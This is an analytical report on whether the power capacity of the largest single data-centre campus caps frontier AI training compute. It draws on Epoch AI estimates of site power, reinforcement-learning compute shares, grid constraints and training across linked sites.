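*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) reported that AI companies were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a later report from the same firm, SemiAnalysis, describes the companies as focused on scaling it up. Its main example is OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months only through training after pretraining. This example does not show how many chips pretraining and the later training each used.

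The figures for Cursor's models look more precise, but neither describes a company that trains its own frontier model from the beginning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports Cursor's statement that reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model. PulseAugur's *Fireworks AI enables training of trillion-parameter MoE models*, a summary page, quotes a post in which Fireworks AI states that 85% of the compute behind the gains of Composer 2 and 2.5 went to reinforcement learning. Cursor started from a model that another company had pretrained, and the 85% seems to exclude that pretraining.

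The share of rollouts within reinforcement learning is better documented. INTELLECT-2's ratio puts it at about 80% of the arithmetic, and for Kimi K2 it was 87% of the time. Rollouts take even more chip time than their arithmetic suggests, because a chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for its own memory. If rollouts take 80% of the compute in reinforcement learning, the part of a run that needs closely coupled chips is:

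| Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Update steps | Coupled in total | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 92% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 72% |

The trend towards reinforcement learning could reverse. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, which gives it a reason to spend more on pretraining again. Better software could also shrink the rollouts' share. *Seer*'s method cut Kimi K2's rollout time by a third, to 8,267 seconds. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to grow instead, because models fail more often on harder problems and need more attempts for each useful one.

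Experiments are a large and less disputed part of the uncoupled work. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company can therefore spread most of its chips over many sites, but its largest single run still needs its coupled chips at the same time.

### What still has to be close together

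Fireworks AI argues that reinforcement learning does not require one giant cluster, but says the trainer needs "dense, tightly coupled hardware". Even rollouts need some chips close together, because each copy of a large model is spread over many of them. At about one byte per parameter, Ye and colleagues' mock trillion-parameter model took up 16 GPUs, or two servers.

The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario would take up 72 terabytes at the same precision. An NVL72 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so one copy would need at least six racks, not counting memory for the text in progress. Each rack in that scenario draws about 0.2 megawatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so six need about 1.2 megawatts. A developer can find that much power in far more places than a gigawatt.

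The update steps are harder to move. For Composer 2's updates, Cursor divided both the experts and the long texts eight ways among its chips, which exchange data within every layer. Complete replicas of the model could sit at different sites and exchange only gradients, as in pretraining, but the gradients are large. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives their size as 128 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters at 32 bits each. It proposes a method related to DiLoCo that sends less data.

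Sites may be able to exchange gradients more easily in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because the steps can be longer. INTELLECT-2's trainer made eight updates in about 22 minutes, or one every 165 seconds. If a trillion-parameter model's updates took that long, sites could exchange its gradients with a 5% delay over about 2 Tbps, compared with 64 Tbps for 5-second steps. A frontier developer would probably use a much larger trainer to finish sooner, which would shorten the steps and increase the bandwidth needed.

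Even if 90% of a 10 GW run went to reinforcement learning, the coupled work would still use about 2.8 GW of chips on average.

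## Power at a single site: how large one campus can get

No campus operating in late 2026 could power 2.8 GW of coupled chips. The site with the most power for computing is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the site's computing equipment at about 1,037 MW. With cooling and other overheads, the whole site can draw roughly 1.2 GW.

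### What the megawatts include

IT power is the power that a site's computing equipment can draw. Total site power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates the ratios between these and other levels of power for sites with Nvidia's GB200 racks, and the table applies them to a single GPU. HPE, which sells these racks, rates one with 72 GPUs at 132 kW, or about 1.8 kW per GPU. The GPU itself takes about 1.2 kW of that.

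| What the figure includes | Multiply by | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU alone | | 1.2 kW |
| Its share of the server, with ordinary processors and internal connections | 1.53 | 1.8 kW |
| All IT equipment, including switches between servers | 1.14 | 2.1 kW |
| The whole site | 1.4 | 2.9 kW |

Only about 41% of a site's peak power therefore reaches the GPUs. The last ratio varies between companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

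Announcements often give the total power of the finished site, which is hard to compare with estimates of IT power. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW for its Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 824 MW. Multiplying by 1.4 to convert to total power gives about 1.15 GW, so the campus has roughly reached its planned size.

When Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* appeared in April 2026, only 0.3 GW was operating at Abilene. The whole Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but that capacity would be spread across seven American sites, averaging about 1.3 GW each.

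Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### The largest sites in operation

Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, so its entries correspond roughly to single campuses. It measures their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. The table gives its estimates for November 2026, with total power calculated from its default ratios.

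| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | Total power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1.3 GW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.8 GW | 769,000 |

Fifth by power is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 MW.

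Colossus 2 led the ranking in September. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, New Carlisle passed it on 19 October, when New Carlisle's estimated IT power rose from 910 to 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain, because Epoch AI infers many of these figures from cooling equipment in satellite images. It expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the estimates for the two sites differ by only 10%. Colossus 2 probably draws more total power, since its cooling is likely to be less efficient.

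New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2 but a quarter less computing power, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2.

Estimates for individual sites can also change a lot. In June, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus campus as a recent record holder, with about 760,000 H100 equivalents. In late November, Prometheus was not in the top five, although the fifth site had only 637,000. Epoch AI must have revised either its estimate or what it counts as part of the campus.

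Since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The ratio between the two annual rates, about 1.4, matches the 40% a year by which leading AI chips have been improving in energy efficiency.

### From megawatts to training compute

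The assumptions in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario can convert a site's power into the largest run it could support. For Colossus 2, the calculation is:

1. A rack with 72 GPUs draws 132 kW. Adding 10% for switches and other equipment brings it to 145 kW of IT power.
2. Dividing 946 MW by 145 kW gives about 6,500 racks, or 470,000 GPUs.
3. Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6e17 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, so together they reach 2.3e21.
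4. At 30% utilisation, they perform 7e20 useful FLOP per second.
5. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 6e27 FLOP.

That is twelve times the estimate for Grok 4. By the same method, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 6.4e27 FLOP in 100 days. A gigawatt of total site power supports about 4.8e27 FLOP, using the scenario's ratio of 1.35 between total site power and IT power.

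Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* offers a check, because its figures rest partly on the chip counts in a stock-market filing by SpaceX. The report puts the site's peak speed at 2.2e21 FLOP per second, which would give 5.7e27 FLOP in 100 days. The filing accounts for at least 440,000 GPUs. Using Hardwareluxx's count of 550,000 instead would raise the result by a quarter.

A real run would probably be smaller. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. If they shared it equally, each could train a model with about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days, which is still four times Grok 4's training compute. Each would also need some of its chips for experiments and for serving users. At other sites, the buildings may not be on one network.

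The type of chip also matters. The power-based method gives 6.7e27 FLOP for New Carlisle, but Epoch AI's estimate of its actual chips gives only 4.2e27. Colossus 2 has two generations of Nvidia GPUs, and in a synchronous run across the whole site the older chips would slow down the newer ones unless the developer gave the older chips less work.

Utilisation is the factor with the widest range. Epoch AI has seen values from 17% to 55% in notable training runs, which would put a run on all of Colossus 2 between 3.4e27 and 1.1e28 FLOP. Training in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these totals, though Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use 8 bits.

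### Sites under construction and campuses on paper

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. These are the largest on its list, again with total power from its default ratios:

| Site | Planned IT power | Planned total power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 2028 |
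| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | 2027 |

With today's racks, the Wisconsin site could support a training run of about 1.5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Newer chips would allow more. In June, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, enough for about 1.9e28 FLOP in the same time, despite having less power than the Wisconsin site.

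Planned campuses can be delayed or scaled back. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. Epoch AI had forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but it had 1.1 million in November. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than that before the second half of 2027. It had expected a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with about 3.5 million H100 equivalents, to help bring the record for the largest site back to its earlier trend, but by late October it had cut its projection for the campus to 2.25 million.

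Companies have proposed far larger campuses. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. The largest are multi-gigawatt AI campuses that would generate their own power off the grid.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank is planning one of the biggest campuses, at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) reported in March that the campus would draw 10 GW, with about $33 billion of gas-fired generation by the end of the decade. By August the planned capacity had fallen to 8 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The first phase would be 800 MW, less than Colossus 2 already has.

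In Wyoming, the developer Crusoe is building a 1.8 GW campus that it says could grow to 10 GW. Hyperion could also grow well beyond the 2 GW that Epoch AI expects it to need in 2028. S&P Global reports that state regulators have approved more than 2.2 GW of gas plants for Hyperion and that the utility, Entergy, wants to build another 5.2 GW, which would bring the total to about 7.4 GW.

### What limits one site

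Power plants cost little compared with the data centres they serve. Entergy's 5.2 GW of plants would cost $12.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre and its chips at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. The obstacles to powering a large campus are mostly time, physical infrastructure and permission.

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that American grid operators took more than 55 months to process a request for a connection of 200 MW or more. Developers now build large data centres in under two years, so a campus that requested its connection when construction began could be finished but without power for two and a half years.

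The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus would need more than one of them or a lot of power generation nearby. SoftBank's plan included $4.2 billion of transmission lines. China, India and the EU have built direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 GW.

**The size of power plants.** The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). At least 27 plants exceed 2.5 GW, but Epoch AI found that long-term contracts probably already cover much of their output. The most recent plants above 3 GW took around five years to build. Buying from an existing plant can also cause disputes. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid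 costs.

A utility that builds power lines and plants for one customer could lose its investment if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. Epoch AI suggests that utilities may therefore prefer several smaller customers in different regions, who would be easier to replace. Very large loads also make the grid harder to run, since a big GPU cluster's power draw can swing by hundreds of megawatts.

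Some utilities have accepted the risk. Louisiana regulators voted 4–1 to approve three Entergy gas plants to serve Meta's Hyperion campus alone (Muller, 2025). Fortune (2026) described plans for ten plants in all, of which the other seven still needed approval. Entergy says Meta pays the full cost of its service, but consumer groups dispute this.

**Gas and on-site generation.** Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power themselves. SpaceXAI cleared the land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had 946 MW of IT power there by June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the site's energy equipment, which includes gas turbines, could support about 900 MW of that IT power.

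In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, and considered it hard to exceed that without a large gas pipeline. Colossus 2 and the proposals in Uptime Institute's count have since made that observation out of date, though nobody has yet run a campus of several gigawatts on off-grid power. Epoch AI also said that on-site power is generally a stopgap until a grid connection is ready, as at Abilene.

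**Local politics.** SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Its earlier Memphis site was already controversial. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the company installed turbines at that site.

Electricity prices are another source of opposition. An independent market monitor found that data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Some industry observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts instead. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* lists growing public opposition among the risks to the Ohio project.

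In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Epoch AI tracks 14 large AI sites there, twice as many as in any other state, so a long pause would affect the industry's main location.

Data centres could get connected to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if new data centres cut their use for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. But that capacity is spread over the whole country, and a single campus could use only what its local lines can deliver.

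### Forecasts of site power and training power

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that one campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that 5 GW would be difficult. Epoch AI thought more than 10 GW unlikely, because that was about as much as it expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, to draw by then.

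Campuses reached the low end of that range four years early. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt or more during the year. By November only New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt of IT power, though three sites had probably passed a gigawatt of total power. If the Wisconsin campus reaches 2.7 GW in 2028 as planned, the largest site would have to nearly double in the following two and a half years to reach 5 GW. The top of the range therefore looks achievable. A campus of 8 or 10 GW by 2030 would require SoftBank or one of the others to build almost everything it has proposed, on schedule.

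Forecasts of training demand are higher. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW if its power kept doubling every year. A later projection by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, puts the largest single training runs at 4 to 16 GW by 2030, which implies growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The researchers did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they were least confident about the upper end of the range.

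The demand projection is still unconfirmed, because Grok 4, released in July 2025, remains the largest training run with a published estimate. Supply is easier to track. The record for power at one site has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, within the range projected for training runs. But growth from New Carlisle today to Wisconsin in mid-2028 would be only about 1.6-fold a year. Unless a developer starts and finishes an even larger site in that time, power at the largest campus will grow more slowly than Epoch AI expects for the largest training run.

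## Does the size of the largest site limit training compute?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The largest training runs need chips that work as one closely synchronised system.
2. Such a system has to sit on one site.
3. At any given date, a site can draw only so much power.
4. Developers want larger runs than that power allows.

If all four hold, the largest site caps training compute.

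The argument is strongest as a claim about growth. The cap rises as larger sites open, but computing capacity at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Once a run fills the largest site, training compute could grow only as fast as the capacity of the largest site does. This version of the argument assumes that training across linked sites is too wasteful for any developer to choose, but not that it is impossible.

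A 2024 internet forum post forecast a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs used for the best models would slow significantly straight after GPT-5. Its author reasoned that the next tenfold increase would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 GW, which did not exist, and assumed that nobody could train efficiently across several data centres. The author went no higher than 33% partly because of doubts about that assumption. A later note on the post says the forecast was probably wrong because distributed training seemed to be solved.

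The view that large pretraining runs need one contiguous cluster was also held outside forums. Epoch AI, which disagrees with it, called it conventional wisdom in 2025.

### Does the whole run need to be synchronised?

Pretraining and the update steps of reinforcement learning need closely synchronised chips, but rollouts do not. If a developer produces the rollouts elsewhere, the site limits only the coupled part of the run:

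largest run = what the site can compute ÷ coupled share of the run

If rollouts take 80% of the compute in reinforcement learning, the formula gives:

| Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Coupled share of the run | Largest run, relative to one site working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 28% | 3.6 times |

The other sites would need four times the trainer's capacity while reinforcement learning lasts.

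Developers can also move work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training.

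That saving cannot be repeated every year. The premise is too strong as stated, but correcting it only postpones the problem, since even a 3.6-fold gain from moving rollouts elsewhere would equal less than ten months of growth at the historical rate.

### Does the synchronised part have to sit on one site?

The size of the largest site need not limit training compute, because distant sites need to exchange only gradients. When Nvidia split a run between data centres 1,000 km apart, the run lost less than 4% of its speed. Developers who cannot get enough fibre can use local updates, which let sites exchange data less often.

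However, no developer has disclosed a frontier training run across distant sites, which may suggest that linking them is expensive or unreliable. But companies seldom say where they train, so they might well not disclose such a run. Few had needed one by late 2025, according to Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, which could also explain why none has been reported.

OpenAI needed more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. The company's chief system architect, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, described many separate streams of work that had to come together in a short time. The clusters may have been close together, so the example is better evidence of how much work it takes to link clusters than of how distance affects training.

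In an earlier interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*, Russinovich called training across data centres "inevitable" and said it might be the only feasible way to train some models. He also suggested that the sites would have to be fairly close together. Microsoft has since linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, 1,100 km apart, so it now seems less concerned about distance.

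The missing frontier run is weak evidence that linking fails and better evidence that developers prefer to avoid it.

### What linking sites would add today

Linking data centres helps most when a company's computing capacity is spread across many sites. The table gives capacity in H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's June 2026 list of data centres, and includes capacity that Epoch then expected by November.

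| Sites | Largest single site | All the sites together | Gain from linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 15 sites | 310,000 | 2.2 million | 7 times |
| Google, four sites around Omaha and Lincoln | 160,000 | 510,000 | 3.2 times |
| OpenAI: Abilene and Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin | 1 million | 2.2 million | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic: three of Amazon's sites | 820,000 | 1.5 million | 1.8 times |

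At 30% utilisation, Google's largest listed site could do about 1.6e27 FLOP in 100 days, and all 15 of its listed sites together could do about 1.1e28. Google therefore has the most to gain from training across data centres, which may be why it has said more about it than any other developer.

These totals are rough. Epoch AI's database covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, so each company probably has more computing than its total shows. The companies also share some of the sites and use most of their chips for other work. A training run on all of a company's sites would leave no chips for its experiments or its users.

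### How long would one site be enough?

A developer whose site has limited power can still increase training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. A developer who trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms.

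The table compares the largest site with the training run we would see if compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4. Site capacities come from Epoch AI, and the calculation assumes 30% utilisation.

| Date | Run on the fivefold trend | Largest site, 100 days | Largest site, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 1.6e27 | 4.2e27 |
| November 2026 | 4.4e27 | 5.8e27 | 1.6e28 |
| January 2028 (planned sites) | 2.8e28 | 1.9e28 | 5.2e28 |

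On this trend, a 100-day run would outgrow the largest site in early 2027, and a nine-month run would do so in mid-2028. The limit would come sooner for a developer that shares its site with others or whose own largest site is smaller.

The premise about power is true, and it would begin to matter within months if developers were still following the historical trend.

### Do developers want runs that large?

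The published record suggests that AI developers have not been trying to use the full capacity of their sites for training runs. Grok 4 was still the largest run with a published compute estimate a year after its release, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train.

Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, but Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5.

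A shortage of site capacity does not easily explain the choice. Epoch AI lists Project Osmium, a Microsoft site used by OpenAI, as having 150,000 H100 equivalents in March 2025. At 30% utilisation, the site could have done 1e27 FLOP in about 130 days. A run that began in March would have ended in July, leaving a month for post-training and testing before GPT-5's release in August.

Epoch AI offers an explanation that fits this timetable. OpenAI got better returns from scaling post-training than from pretraining, but the new methods needed many experiments and a lot of high-quality data before they could work on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

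OpenAI was not short of compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

GPT-5 is evidence that a developer can improve its models for a while without larger training runs, but it is poor evidence that demand for larger runs has ended. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. It expected this growth to become unsustainable within about a year, once post-training took up a large share of the whole budget, and therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no published estimate of its training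 compute to test the prediction against.

### Chips, money, build times and data

Linking sites cannot overcome a shortage of chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was under way. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, so each generation of runs took a larger share. At those rates, a single run would need about a quarter of the world's capacity by 2028 or 2029.

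Epoch AI projected in 2024 that one company could devote at most about a quarter of global AI compute to a training run. That may be optimistic, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% in 2025. Once a developer's largest runs use as big a share as it can give them, they can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. The combined computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the historical growth rate of the largest runs.

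Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer takes to go from planning a larger stock of compute to using it.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
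| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so a longer wait at one stage delays the later ones. Epoch AI expects these delays to push back the date when OpenAI's stock of compute is worth a trillion dollars from around 2030 to about 2035.

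Lead times delay growth in a company's total stock of compute, so a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that stock. The lead times are also uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. For the largest investments, the longest wait is for chip factories, and that wait is the same whether the chips go to one site or twenty.

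Epoch AI estimates that a training cluster on the historical trend would cost about $200 billion in 2030. Its August 2026 study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they may increasingly need outside money.

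**Data.** *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that sparse mixture-of-experts models may train best on about 240 tokens per active parameter, twelve times the usual 20. It calculates that a 4e27 FLOP model would need 400 trillion tokens at that ratio, more than all the unfiltered text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. By the same calculation, the 5e28 FLOP run in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario would need about 1,400 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but both take compute.

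None of these limits clearly comes before the others. Until late 2026, the main restraint seems to have been developers' choice to spend compute on experiments and post-training. If they returned to the historical trend, they would reach the limits on site size and chip supply within about two years of each other. Linking sites would relieve only the limit on site size.

### One campus or many in 2030

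In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each limit would allow by 2030. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked sites in the United States | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |

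The compute ranges for a single campus and for linked sites overlap between 2e28 and 3e29 FLOP. The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI projected from the trend falls within both ranges. It is close to the maximum for a single campus, which would need 5 GW for more than 300 days to complete it. In 100 days, the same campus could perform only about 7e28 FLOP.

The geometric midpoint of the range for linked sites is 2e29 FLOP, and that for a single campus is about 5e28, so linking would allow training runs nearly four times larger. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would grow by that factor in about ten months. Comparing the tops of the two ranges gives a factor of almost seven, or 14 months of growth. By these estimates, linking sites delays the power limit by about a year.

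Epoch AI worked out the power for linked sites as follows:

1. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW of it, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of the total and use 80% of its share for one run. That is 26% of the 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

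Allowing for uncertainty at each step widened the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW. The upper end also requires links of several petabits per second.

Several of these inputs have changed since 2024:

| Input | 2024 estimate | Evidence since | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest campus | 1–5 GW in 2030 | Over 1 GW in 2026, and 2.7 GW planned for 2028 | Raises the bottom of the campus range |
| Power for AI | 30 GW in the United States in 2030 | Tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026 | Raises the linked range |
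| Share of AI capacity used by one run | 26% | About 2.5% in 2025 | Lowers the linked range |
| Length of a run | 2–9 months | Growing 1.4-fold a year, and nine months around 2027 | Favours the upper half of both ranges |

The largest change is that the supply of power for AI is growing much faster than Epoch AI assumed, but developers' small share of that supply reduces the effect on the largest training run. A company that used 8% of a 100 GW supply for one run would have the 8 GW that Epoch AI expected, so the middle of the range for linked sites may still be about right, though for different reasons.

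### What a developer would pay to avoid waiting

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link sites only when they have no other option. It expects them to use one site for clusters of up to about 1 GW and, above 10 GW, to prefer linked sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Between about 1 and 10 GW, the choice depends on how much worse a linked run performs than a run at one site, and on how soon a larger site will open.

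One way to compare the two is to convert lost compute into lost time. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that starts a year late needs five times the compute to be in the same position relative to its rivals. A smaller delay is worth proportionately less:

equivalent delay in years = ln(compute needed ÷ compute needed at one site) ÷ ln 5

A training run across linked sites that needs 25% more compute is therefore equivalent to a delay of ln 1.25 ÷ ln 5 = 0.14 years, or 51 days. The table uses the same calculation to convert the estimated losses from different ways of linking sites into delays.

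| How the sites train | Extra compute for an equally good model | Waiting is better if a large enough site opens within |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step, with the same batch size | 5% | 11 days |
| Local updates on four sites | 6% | 13 days |
| Synchronising at every step, with batches doubled to the critical size | 40% | 11 weeks |
| Local updates on eight sites | 25–50% | 7–13 weeks |

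A developer would need to expect a penalty of about 125% to prefer a six-month wait, and 400% to prefer a year. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, so waiting for a site that is still only planned makes little sense at any of the penalties in the table. Waiting makes more sense when the site is almost finished.

The fibre network adds less than 2% to the cost of the sites and chips, even on the higher estimate, so it barely changes the comparison.

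Two equal sites have twice the compute of one, so if splitting a training run across them doubles the compute it needs, the developer gains nothing over using one site. In practice the acceptable increase is smaller, because the run takes up a second site that would otherwise be used for experiments, rollouts or serving users.

These figures also assume that the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year. If their growth slowed to 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the largest sites, a 25% penalty would be equivalent to a 68-day wait instead of a 51-day one.

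The engineering work may cost more than the network. Epoch AI expects linked runs to need more complicated software for saving copies of the model, scheduling work and synchronising the sites. Builders would also have to find skilled workers in several places. The table leaves out these costs, but the same formula can be used to estimate them. If engineers needed three extra months to get a linked run working, the delay would cost the developer as much as using 50% more compute. Much of that work would carry over to the next run.
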